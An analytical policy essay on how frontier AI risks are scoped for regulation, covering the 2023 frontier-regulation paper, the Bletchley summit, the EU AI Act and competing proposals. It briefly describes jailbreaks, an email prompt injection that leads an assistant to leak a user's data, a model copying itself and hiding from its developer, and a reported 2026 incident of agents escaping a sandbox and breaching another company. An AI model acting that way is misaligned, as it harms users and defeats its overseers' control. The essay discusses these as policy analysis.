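# Deciding which AI risks count as frontier risks to public safety

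## Where the criterion came from and what it says

Some lawmakers and companies have written rules for artificial intelligence (AI) that deliberately cover only a few of the ways it can harm people. For example, a legislator could reasonably write new rules for the developer of a chatbot that helps a novice make a pathogen, but leave a hiring tool that rejects applicants unfairly to employment law, without believing that unfair rejection matters less. The hiring tool need not be advanced, since even a simple scoring formula that copies an employer's past decisions will copy the employer's prejudices. In many countries discrimination law already applies to the employer, and a court can order compensation for the people turned away. Useful help with a pathogen would take a very capable model, which few companies can build, and an outbreak could kill many people before anyone traced it to its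 source.

The scoping criterion determines whether a risk falls under rules made for the most capable models. The version used in this kind of policy covers help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control, and leaves bias, privacy, job loss and similar harms to other rules.

Several terms recur in every version of the test. A foundation model is a model trained on broad data, such as a large share of the text on the internet, that can be adapted to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. They usually start by learning to predict the next word or fragment of a word, and their training produces abilities that range from translation to programming. A narrow model does one job, such as reading number plates or recommending videos. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability so far, so the models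 that qualify change as newer ones overtake older ones. A dangerous capability is something a model can do, or help a person do, that could lead to severe harm. That harm can result from misuse, when a person deliberately uses a model to cause it, or from loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

### The definition of 2023

The criterion took shape in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which argued for regulating what it called frontier AI models. It defined these as foundation models with very advanced abilities that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Its 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose products the rules would cover. They cautioned that authorship did not mean agreement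 with every claim.

The harms they had in mind were significant physical harm, or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, through deliberate misuse or by accident. They did not claim to know where a capability becomes dangerous enough to count. They offered four examples:

- enabling a non-expert to design and make new biological or chemical weapons
- producing and spreading very persuasive disinformation, tailored to each recipient, with little instruction from the user
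- offensive cyber capabilities beyond anything seen before, with catastrophic harm as a possible result
- escaping human control through deception and concealment

The word "could" matters in the definition because many of the safeguards that Anderljung and colleagues proposed apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. A definition that required proof would come too late. They judged that no model in public use in 2023 had capabilities of this severity. But nobody could reliably predict when such capabilities would appear, and they thought regulators should assume that the next generation of leading models might have them. They suggested the amount of computation used in training as a first rough marker, with an example figure of 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), which they estimated would cost close to $100 million or more in computing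 alone.

Anderljung and colleagues use the words "foundation models" to exclude narrow systems too, however dangerous. One such system, built for drug discovery, returned more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, when researchers set it to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. Someone who builds a tool to maximise toxicity intends the harm or can at least foresee it, so existing law should already cover that person, and legislators should amend it where it does not. The developer of a foundation model, however, may get a dangerous capability as a by-product that no one sought or noticed. Such unexpected capabilities are one of three regulatory problems on which the paper rests its case, along with the difficulty of preventing misuse after release and the speed at which models spread.

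The authors said their definition was too imprecise for use in law. To find out whether the rules apply to a model, a regulator must first estimate whether the model could be dangerous, which is much of what the rules are supposed to establish. Some of them preferred a definition that doesn't refer to danger and covers all development aimed at new and broad capabilities, for example any training run that uses more computation than went into the models already in use. A regulator could apply that definition before training starts. However, it would also cover large models that turn out to be harmless, which weakens the link between the rule and the reason for having it.

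The paper described the rules for frontier models as one part of a wider set of AI policies and called for urgent action on the risks of existing systems. It proposed the narrow scope as a way to divide the work.

### What the AI Safety Summit put in and left out

The British government adopted a similar division when it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government's official introduction to the meeting, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that handle a wide variety of tasks at least as well as the most advanced models of the day. The government addressed danger separately from this definition, by limiting the summit's topics to a small set of harms "most likely to be realised at the frontier".

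It focused on two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control. Its example of misuse was a bad actor who uses new AI capabilities to help carry out a biological attack, a cyberattack or interference with critical systems. Loss of control covered the risks from advanced systems whose conduct people would want to keep in line with human values and intentions. This is slightly narrower than the definition by Anderljung and colleagues, which covered accidents in general, including those that involve no loss of control.

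The same document lists risks the summit would not focus on: misinformation, bias and discrimination, and the potential for mass automation. The UK government wrote that it did not mean to minimise these risks, but that existing international processes and each country's domestic policy could best address them. It cited work at the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the Hiroshima AI Process, as well as its own white paper on AI regulation, and said the summit would complement these efforts without duplicating them. This argument for dividing the work depends on the other bodies actually producing something. The choice drew protests at the time from people who work on the harms left out.

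Two details of this scope matter for what came later. First, the line separates risks directly and models only indirectly. The government accepted that the wider societal risks come from AI "both at the frontier and not". If an employer had used the world's most capable model to screen applicants, any unfair rejections would still have fallen outside the summit's focus, because a much weaker tool could have produced them.

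The other is disinformation. Anderljung and colleagues had listed highly persuasive, personalised disinformation among their four dangerous capabilities, but the British government left misinformation to other forums. The two positions could be compatible, since ordinary false content needs no frontier model while mass-produced, individually tailored persuasion might. Neither document makes that distinction, though, and persuasion has remained hard to classify.

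The summit documents also differed on narrow systems. The summit's introduction allowed for a small number of specific narrow systems with dangerous capabilities. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper prepared for the meeting and not a statement of policy, left out even powerful ones such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

### One condition or two

A few days before the summit, Caetano and Simpson-Young (2023) of the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote in *Gradient Institute policy recommendations for the AI Safety Summit* that the meeting would deal only with risks that are "to a great extent specific to frontier AI models". They added that these "happen to be risks that pose a threat to public safety".

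Read literally, that sentence sets one condition, that a risk be specific to frontier models. The threat to public safety is an observation about the risks that meet that condition. Whether one condition is enough depends on what "frontier" means, and two documents about the summit, both from 2023, disagreed on that. In the British discussion paper, frontier AI included the models behind ChatGPT. Caetano and Simpson-Young excluded the models that the public could use through ChatGPT, because they required a frontier model both to match the most advanced systems and to be potentially dangerous. One example that met both requirements, in their view, was an early, unreleased version of GPT-4, which had given details of how to build a bomb or synthesise dangerous chemicals when asked.

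*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) compares the two kinds of definition, by relative capability and by capability plus risk, and concludes that the term still has no agreed meaning. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, from the follow-up summit in Seoul, use the relative-capability definition.

A risk can be specific to frontier models without being severe, so severity has to be a separate condition. This is true even if danger is part of the definition of a frontier model, because a dangerous model can also cause trivial problems that no other model could cause. It is more obvious if "frontier" refers to capability alone, which is how this report uses the word from here on.

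A test of specificity alone would admit risks that don't threaten public safety. Suppose a new model could write mathematical papers with errors too subtle for referees to find, and journals filled up with false theorems. Only a frontier model could do this. Mathematicians would have good reason to complain, but nobody's life would be in danger, and few people would want the same regime for it as for help with pathogens. A test of severity alone would admit dangers that don't depend on frontier models, such as the drug-discovery system that found the toxic molecules and, in principle, any dangerous laboratory or chemical plant that runs on ordinary software. In 2023 the two conditions picked out the same short list, so the phrase "happen to be" caused no problems, but they might not always do so.

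The scoping criterion therefore has two parts. A risk falls under rules made for frontier models if:

1. it depends largely on capabilities found only in the most capable general-purpose models, and
2. it threatens severe harm to public safety.

A risk must meet both conditions. The statement leaves out misuse and loss of control because they are ways a harm can come about, and a risk that arises in either way can still fail the criterion. For example, a teenager who uses a chatbot to write an insulting message is misusing it, but that is not a frontier risk. The word "largely" keeps the hedge in Caetano and Simpson-Young's "to a great extent". Without it, almost no risk would meet the criterion, since people tried to make biological weapons and break into power grids long before any language model existed. With it, however, someone has to judge how much of a risk is due to the model.

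The hiring tool fails the first condition of this test. It very probably fails the second too, because "public safety" here refers to mass or irreversible harm, and the harm to applicants, though serious for each of them, is neither. The pathogen case passes both, assuming the model gives the novice something that a search engine or an older model would not.

### The criterion in 2026

The idea is still in use. The most prominent recent example is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition in a series of scientific assessments that the governments at the Bletchley summit started under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cover only "emerging risks", which they define as "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". They leave out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had included. One reason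 they give is that evidence is thinnest at the frontier, so a careful synthesis helps policymakers most there. The second, which repeats the British argument of 2023, is that other bodies, in particular a scientific panel of the United Nations, are looking at the broader effects.

In practice, Bengio and colleagues cover more risks than the two-condition test would include. They have chapters on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but also on AI-generated content in scams and sexual imagery, unreliable outputs, labour markets, and human autonomy, where they discuss apps that simulate companionship. The labour market chapter covers mass automation, which the summit had left to others. Their stated focus includes only the first of the two conditions, and they apply it loosely. This broad scope is easier to defend in a scientific review, which imposes no duties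 and makes no policy recommendations, than it would be in a statute.

The review also describes a change in the pathogen case. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues had found no sufficiently dangerous model, and their definition treated the risk as a possible future one. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not prove that the models would help, and experts still disagree about how much the practical difficulty of laboratory work protects the public.

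Others use the word "frontier" without this limit. In the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by Chinese and international contributors, the term covers the most capable models, both general-purpose and specialised, and the agents and robots built on them. The report groups the risks into five areas, which include misuse, catastrophic risk, information integrity, and slow social effects on employment and education. The World Internet Conference considers three areas most pressing because their harms are already visible: information integrity, crime and misuse, and failures in critical systems. It calls for forward-looking assessment of catastrophic risks, whose triggers remain poorly understood. A policy can therefore define its subject by the frontier of capability and still reject the narrow scope, so a document's title does not reliably show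 which criterion it applies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) contains a more detailed version of the criterion. The company tracks a capability most closely only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not possible with existing tools unless frontier AI is also used), and either instantaneous or irremediable.

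## The argument for covering only these risks

A legislature could write one law for every harm that AI causes, so the narrow scope needs a defence. Its supporters rarely set out the whole case in one place, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Dangerous capabilities can appear in a general-purpose model without its developer expecting or noticing them.
2. Nobody can fully rely on the safeguards that a developer puts on a model in public use.
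3. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it or a thief has copied it.
4. Some duties must therefore fall on the developer, before release.
5. Such duties are costly, so the law should impose them only where the possible harm is very large.
6. Most other harms depend on how someone uses a system, and existing regulators can deal with them there.

The first three premises come from Anderljung and colleagues, who presented them as three regulatory problems and drew the fourth premise from them. The last two rest on a general idea of proportionate regulation and on the division of work that the British government defended in 2023. The premises also explain, less directly, why a risk has to depend on frontier models to count as a frontier risk. If anyone can already download a model with a given capability, a duty on the developer of the next model comes too late to restrict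 access to that capability.

The premises mainly support the claim that the covered risks need a different instrument, which is separate from the claim that they matter more than discrimination or job loss. The points about unexpected capabilities, weak safeguards, copying and existing regulators concern who can act against a harm, and when. They would be just as true if the harm were mild. Only the point about cost involves the size of the harm, and it compares the harm with the cost of the duty. To show that pathogens and loss of control matter more overall, someone would have to estimate how likely they are and how bad they would be, then compare the result with the harm that biased or unsafe systems do to people every year. The six premises include no such comparison. Someone who expects job loss to be the worst effect of AI can accept all of them, and the premises cannot settle whether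 frontier rules distract from present harms, which is a dispute about priorities.

### Capabilities that nobody planned

Developers can predict fairly well how a model's overall error rate will fall as they train it with more data and computation, but individual abilities are harder to predict. Anderljung and colleagues noted that modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi had all improved abruptly in some language models. Developers also cannot test for every ability, because a general-purpose model might turn out to be good at almost any task.

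Abilities can also grow after release. Users found that models solve more problems when told to reason step by step, which requires no change to the model. A model with access to a search engine or a calculator can do things it can't do alone. Customers may also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on data they choose.

Some researchers doubt that the sudden jumps are real, and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged the dispute. The premise holds either way, because an ability that grew smoothly can still surprise a developer who never thought to measure it.

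A harder objection is that if nobody can foresee what a model will do, tests before release will miss things too. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay treats AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, like electricity or the internet, that people can keep under control. Narayanan and Kapoor think methods that rely on analysing risks in advance suit AI badly, because the risks are so hard to establish before anyone uses the system. Anderljung and colleagues had themselves written that developers learned much of what they knew about their models' limits by releasing them to some users first.

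The best reply is that a test can find the dangers someone thought to look for, and that the proposal does not rely on a single test. It includes monitoring after release and a new risk assessment whenever someone discovers a significant new ability. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it means we should expect less from the early tests.

 A clean result shows only that the testers did not find a danger.

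### Safeguards that fail and copies that stay

The usual safeguard is to train a model to refuse harmful requests. Users get around it with jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model ignore its developer's restrictions. Outsiders can also hide instructions in material that the model reads. For example, an email that looks harmless to its recipient may contain text that leads an AI assistant to send the recipient's private data to the attacker.

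Better training might fix some of this, but the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on facts the model doesn't have. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of phishing, in which a fraudster sends a message that tricks someone into giving up a password. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or fraud. They conclude that the main defences against phishing belong in email filters, browsers and staff training, and those against biological weapons at the point where someone orders the materials.

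Two of the best-known critics of rules for models accept the premise about safeguards, and hold it more firmly than its original proponents did, but reject what others infer from it. If refusals worked reliably, a developer could train a model to refuse and then release it to everyone. Since they don't, the developer's strongest remaining control is deciding whether to release the model, and to whom. Phishing is a favourable example for the critics because companies have spent decades building defences against it. Whether downstream defences would work as well against a pathogen depends on how thoroughly suppliers check their orders.

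The premise about copying concerns a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. Once other people have copies of the weights, the developer can no longer withdraw the model. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Running a model also costs far less than training it, so many more people can misuse a frontier model than could build one. Competitors can also catch up without a leak. Anderljung and colleagues found that they commonly matched or beat a newly announced result within one to two years.

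This last fact complicates the argument, because holding back one developer's model does not hold back the capability for long. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. On that estimate, duties before release do little more than delay the spread of a capability. A few months could be enough for a software company to repair a flaw before attackers find it, but not for anyone to build vaccine factories.

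### Rules for uses, models or companies

Someone could accept all this and still deny that the duty should fall on the developer. On one common view, the law should regulate what people do with AI, not the technology itself. Developers would then stay free to experiment, and whoever chose to use a system for lending or policing would be responsible for that use. Narayanan and Kapoor broadly agree, though they make an exception for transparency duties on developers. They point out that most high-risk sectors already have strict rules, which apply whether or not anyone uses AI.

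Anderljung and colleagues thought such rules were useful but would leave a gap. Although a regulator can inspect a hospital or a power company, it can't list everyone who might find a dangerous ability in a general-purpose model. The most worrying users, such as criminals and hostile governments, are also the least likely to comply.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that some dangers arise during training. If a model has learned to deceive people, its users will usually be unable to detect this or do much about it, and they may be the ones it deceives. Dean Ball, who later became a White House adviser on AI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, propose regulating large developers as companies instead of basing frontier rules mainly on models or their uses.

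| What the rule targets | What brings the duties into force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | A type of decision, such as hiring or lending | Texas House Bill 1709, under consideration until March 2025 |
| Models | A property of the model, such as the computation used to train it | California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024 |
| Companies | A property of the developer, such as its yearly spending on AI research | Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal |

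Their second complaint is that rules for uses are burdensome. The Texas bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that could materially affect a person's access to services or jobs. They argue that, read literally, the bill might have required an employer to prepare both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. They concede that a court might have rejected that reading.

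The bill was about discrimination rather than pathogens or deceptive models, so it is weak evidence on how to handle frontier risks. It also raises a problem for the sixth premise, which leaves discrimination to this sort of regulation. If rules for uses are as clumsy as Ball and Ramakrishnan believe, they may also give people poor protection from harms outside the frontier regime.

Their case against rules for models is stronger. Training computation is an increasingly rough guide to what a model can do. Rules triggered by a model's dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties. And some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might let a spy steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee who sabotages its security. It might also own a skilled autonomous agent without knowledge of pathogens and a much weaker model with that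 knowledge. Neither would be very dangerous until someone connected them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore suggest, as an illustration, a law covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies with banks, where an internal failure can make a safe product dangerous overnight, rather than with drug makers, whose drugs rarely become riskier after leaving the factory because management gets worse. For the same reason, they would have developers report at regular intervals on new capabilities and precautions, so that nobody has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

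Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts already know how to look through such arrangements, and that the attempt would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. They argue that rules for the largest developers would still be necessary if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

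*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had warned a few weeks earlier against generic thresholds based on company size. A relatively small company can build an influential model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did, while a huge company in another industry may only be trying AI out. A threshold based on AI spending excludes the huge company, but it can still miss the small one.

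None of this changes which risks the rules should cover, since Ball and Ramakrishnan also confine their proposal to the novel risks of the most advanced systems. But it does suggest that "before release" is too late for the rules to start. LawAI (2026) describes how OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and broke into another company's systems in July 2026. A duty that began with a public launch would not cover such accidents.

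### What the duties cost

Thorough testing takes skilled people and time, and delay is expensive. Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), explained that developers recover much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Restrictions on published weights also limit open release, which Anderljung and colleagues regarded as an important public good in general because it makes AI cheaper and lets academics study large models and hold their developers to account.

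In most fields, regulators match the burden to the risk. Bommasani and colleagues note, for example, that American banks with at least $250 billion in assets face closer supervision than smaller ones. Regulators' time is also scarce, and if the rules covered every harm from every model, their few technical experts would have little time for each.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that a large possible harm is not enough to justify a restriction. Its probability also matters, and they think nobody has a sound basis for estimating it. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from millions of earlier ones, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes and no precise model to replace it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. These objections are a serious problem for licences and bans, but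 less so for duties to test and disclose, which produce some of the missing evidence. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider producing such evidence arguably the main task of frontier regulation for now.

The argument from cost supports a narrow scope for demanding duties, such as independent audits or limits on release, but gives much less support to a narrow scope for milder duties such as disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues observe that companies already produce much of the information a transparency law would require, so publishing it costs relatively little. They say the same of incident reports, which a company has to write only when something goes wrong. If a duty costs little, its cost is a poor reason to confine it to catastrophic risks. A developer that must publish its tests of whether a model can help with weapons could also publish its tests for bias.

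A single statute can reflect this difference. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a 2026 draft federal bill that would require frontier developers to hire licensed auditors. The bill would also set up work to understand how AI affects the labour market, with no suggestion that auditors should test models for their effect on jobs.

### What existing law can reach

The law already forbids many of the harmful things people do with AI, such as using a stolen identity to commit fraud or sharing child sexual abuse material. In 2023 the governor of California ordered state agencies to review whether their existing powers were adequate for AI. Bommasani and colleagues support that approach. They write that addressing harms from AI does not necessarily require new powers specific to AI, and that a review can show where they are needed.

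The government's powers to deal with frontier risks were less clear. In 2026 the White House intervened over the release of Mythos, an Anthropic model with capabilities relevant to national security. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House had no specific authority to block a release and no set threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. Ball called the result an "informal, highly improvised licensing regime." His complaints that year were about improvised control and its drawbacks, so they don't contradict his earlier case for regulating large developers by statute.

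But a regulator with the power to act may not use it. Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as an example. Researchers still disagree about which harms the platforms cause, companies have had little commercial reason to put safety first, and regulators have been slow. If the everyday harms of AI turn out like this, leaving them to existing regulators may mean that no one addresses them. Supporters of the narrow scope can answer that a frontier law wouldn't help much, since it would miss the simple hiring formula and most other sources of these harms. That is a good reason to repair discrimination law separately, though it doesn't mean anyone will.

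Job loss fits the premise badly for another reason, since an employer who replaces staff with software has often broken no law, and a regulator may find no violation. The remedies include retraining, unemployment insurance and taxes. A stronger reason to leave job loss out of a frontier regime is that it depends on what thousands of employers decide after release, so tests before release are the wrong tool.

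The California report left out labour and the environmental effects of data centres. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that they had focused on frontier models because that was how they understood Governor Gavin Newsom's request. They did not claim that the omitted subjects were less important or that other agencies were dealing with them, and they called them opportunities for further joint work. Some responses to the draft asked for more attention to work and the economy, and the final version listed the subject under future directions.

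This justification rests on the terms of the assignment and supports neither of the two claims about importance and instruments. It also depends on a fairly narrow reading of those terms. The report describes the request as one for help with the "deployment, use, and governance of generative AI", which could have included effects on jobs. The report also covers more than catastrophe. For example, it suggests that lawmakers who want to address large-scale social disruption could set thresholds by how widely people use a model and in what settings, including employment and housing.

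### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, society's capacity to absorb a shock and limit the damage, as an alternative to controlling models. Resilience measures include better security for hospitals and power grids, checks on orders of synthetic DNA, early warning systems, and protection for whistleblowers. They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, their term for attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences or bans on open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download).

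They argue that nonproliferation makes society more fragile. If a few companies supply everyone, a flaw in one model affects thousands of products, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If the weights leak, a country that relied on keeping them secret has no other defence. Restrictions can also take useful tools away from defenders. Programs that search software for flaws faster than any human have been freely available for years and have become a standard part of defence.

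They also reverse the usual ranking of risks, writing that if AI is a normal technology, entrenched bias, job losses in particular occupations, inequality and the erosion of the free press become far more important than the catastrophic risks. This contradicts the claim that the covered risks matter more, but the claim about instruments could still be true. A government could put inequality first and still require a developer to check whether its model helps people make pathogens.

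Kapoor and Narayanan kept this position in 2026 but made some concessions. They now describe voluntary evaluations before release as a relatively mild intervention that, done well, could give defenders time to prepare, and they accept that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They also admit that the American government has done little to build the resilience they recommend, which would need money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

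That admission weakens resilience as a substitute for duties on developers, at least for now. A plan to update a hospital's outdated software doesn't protect the hospital until someone carries it out. But the case for resilience doesn't depend on thinking that AI is normal. *AI is not normal technology* calls the essay's view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong" but accepts that the essay's policy conclusions may be correct, because a country facing such an unusual technology can't risk slowing its own defences. Ball and Ramakrishnan likewise favour massive investment in protecting infrastructure if dangerous capabilities spread.

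The two approaches are compatible as long as developers' duties are limited to testing, security and disclosure. They conflict over open-weight models, which Narayanan and Kapoor want to encourage and a strict regime would have to restrict. Kapoor and Narayanan ask anyone who supports stronger intervention to state its limits in advance, including whether it would ban open-weight releases or require approval for every new model. The scoping criterion can't be used to set those limits, because it covers only which risks to regulate and not how strictly.

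## What it means for a risk to be specific to frontier models

Under the scoping criterion, a risk must depend largely on capabilities found only in the most capable general-purpose models. Policymakers often shorten this to "specific to frontier models", which can mean at least three things. On a strict reading, only frontier models can create the risk. On a graded reading, weaker models or people without AI can create it too, but the risk rises steeply with a model's capability. On a control reading, the developer of a frontier model can do more than anyone else to reduce the risk.

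These readings select different risks. A model copying itself to computers outside the company and hiding there from its developer counts under the strict reading, because only a very capable model could carry out so many steps unnoticed. Breaking into hospital computers doesn't count under that reading, because criminals did it long before language models existed. It does count under the graded reading if the newest models can exploit flaws that older ones miss, since one criminal could then attack many more hospitals. A popular chatbot recommending the wrong dose of a medicine doesn't count under the strict or graded reading, because weaker models make the same kind of mistake, probably more often. The control reading includes it, because the developer can retrain the chatbot, while a patient may not even notice the error.

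| Risk | Strict reading | Graded reading | Control reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself to outside computers and hides from its developer | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Criminals use a model to break into hospital computers | Fails | Passes if the newest models help much more than older ones | Passes only while few developers have such a model |
| A popular chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a medicine | Fails | Fails | Passes |

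The strict reading leaves very little for the rules to cover, since biological weapons and most other kinds of misuse are older than language models. Someone who prefers it could define such a risk more narrowly, as attacks by people who could not have succeeded without a frontier model, and that risk would meet the strict reading by definition. But a regulator would then have to work out which attackers needed the model, which means assessing marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what exists without it.

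The graded reading requires comparing models of different strength. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 100 novices, 1 could finish a dangerous laboratory task alone, 2 could with last year's best model, and 20 could with this year's. Nearly all of the increase came with the newest model, so the risk counts as specific to frontier models. If the figures were 1, 19 and 20, capability would still matter a great deal, but most of the increase would have come with last year's model, and a duty on the developer of the newest model would prevent very little. Someone also has to decide how steep the increase must be for a risk to count.

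The control reading depends on facts unrelated to the model. If every supplier of synthetic DNA checked its orders thoroughly, suppliers might be better placed than developers to prevent a biological attack. The frontier rules would then no longer cover that risk, even though no model had changed. Who can best reduce a risk is a good basis for deciding who should have a duty to reduce it, but a poor test of whether the risk comes from frontier models.

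The phrase "depends largely" falls between the strict and graded readings. It allows some of the risk to exist without frontier models, but most of it has to come from abilities that weaker models lack. The risk would qualify under the first set of invented numbers, where 18 of the 20 successes depended on the newest model, but not under the second, where only 1 of the 20 did.

### The definition in European law

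The EU AI Act contains the fullest legal version of this condition, in two linked definitions. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That impact must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer through the businesses that build on a model to the people who use their products.

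The Act does not explain "specific to" any further. More detail comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote it at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The chapter on safety and security, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Its Appendix 1.2 lists three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, which restate the Act:

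- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market.
- That impact can spread at scale across the value chain.

The appendix adds six contributing characteristics:

- The risk increases with a model's capabilities, or may emerge at the frontier.
- It increases with the model's reach.
- It can materialise quickly, possibly faster than anyone can respond.
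- It can set off other systemic risks or a chain reaction.
- It is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can trigger it and cause disproportionate harm.

Read naturally, the two lists mean that a risk lacking an essential characteristic is not systemic, however many contributing characteristics it has. Contributing characteristics support a judgment that a risk is systemic, but the appendix sets no minimum number.

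Whether a characteristic is essential or only contributing affects which risks count as systemic. Suppose a hospital's fairly weak chatbot reveals thousands of patients' records to strangers. The harm is irreversible, because nobody can make the strangers forget what they read, but it falls outside the definition because it doesn't depend on high-impact capabilities. Now suppose a frontier model allows a small group to shut down card payments across Europe for two days before the banks restore everything. That harm is reversible, but it has all three essential characteristics. If irreversibility were essential and specificity only contributed, the leaked records might count as a systemic risk and the payment failure could not.

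The choice has a large effect because, under the Code, companies start from a long list. When identifying its model's risks, a company considers examples such as major accidents, privacy, discrimination, public mental health, the environment and animal welfare. Many of these harms are hard to reverse. Specificity is the characteristic that removes most of them when a model only does what weaker systems also do. The company must separately consider four named risks, including loss of control, whatever its own list contains.

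OpenAI's framework requires a risk to be either instantaneous or irremediable, while the Code treats speed and irreversibility as contributing factors. A campaign of AI-written persuasion that gradually distorted an election debate in ways people could later undo might therefore count as a systemic risk in Europe but fail OpenAI's test for the capabilities it tracks most closely.

As written, the Code's essential condition is closest to the strict reading, although the word "specific" leaves some room for risks that exist in a weaker form elsewhere. The graded reading appears in the lists as the first contributing characteristic, so a risk that merely grows with capability has not yet met the essential condition. The control reading does not appear in the lists.

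The European Commission has read the Act more loosely. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, attributes systemic risks to the most advanced models "at any given point in time" or to others with an equivalent impact. The Commission considers that models behind the state of the art may also pose these risks because of their reach, scalability or scaffolding, which is software around a model that lets it use tools or work through long tasks. A moderately capable model could therefore come under the rules because it has hundreds of millions of users. The Commission's examples also include harmful discrimination at scale, though it remains disputed whether such harms to fundamental rights belong in this category.

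### When the frontier moves

The definition in Article 3(64) compares a model with the best models of the day, so what counts as high-impact changes over time. In July 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter published it and named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Under a literal reading of the definition, a model that only matches o3 had high-impact capabilities in 2025 but no longer does.

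According to the European Commission, providers of models that came to market before 2 August 2025, such as o3, have until 2 August 2027 to comply with their duties under the EU AI Act. By then, the most advanced models will have had two more years to improve. Article 3(64) compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models, so the capabilities of o3 and its contemporaries would probably no longer qualify. Any duties specific to systemic risk would then depend on other parts of the Act.

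Openly published models make the problem more serious. Suppose that in January a company offers a model, through a paid service, that can break into hospital computers without expert help. No other model can do this, so the risk is specific to the frontier. In March two competitors release better models. In July another developer publishes the weights of a model that matches the one from January. Because better models already exist, its capabilities are no longer high-impact in the relative sense, but the hospitals may be just as vulnerable as they were in January.

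The danger has grown in one respect. In January, the company could watch for suspicious customers and block them. Nobody can monitor or block people who run their own copies of the July model, and those people can remove its refusals with further training. The danger falls only if hospitals used the six months to repair their software.

How soon this happens depends on how far open models trail the frontier. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate a few months at most, which would bring the open model's release forward from July to spring. But an estimate for models in general may not hold for a particular dangerous ability. For example, an open developer that removes material about pathogens from its training data might match the frontier in programming long before it does in biology.

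Arguably, the risk should drop out of the definition, because duties on the next developer come too late to restrict a capability that people can already download. This argument holds from August onward but is weak for the July release itself, which makes the capability impossible to withdraw. A duty on the open developer could still have made a difference just before that release, but a strictly relative definition already excludes the model by then.

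### Relative and fixed definitions

Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who held workshops on this question in 2023, distinguish a definition that changes as the field advances from one that covers any model above a fixed level of risk. A fixed level would keep the July model in scope, but over time it would also cover models far behind the state of the art, which they think does not fit the ordinary meaning of "frontier".

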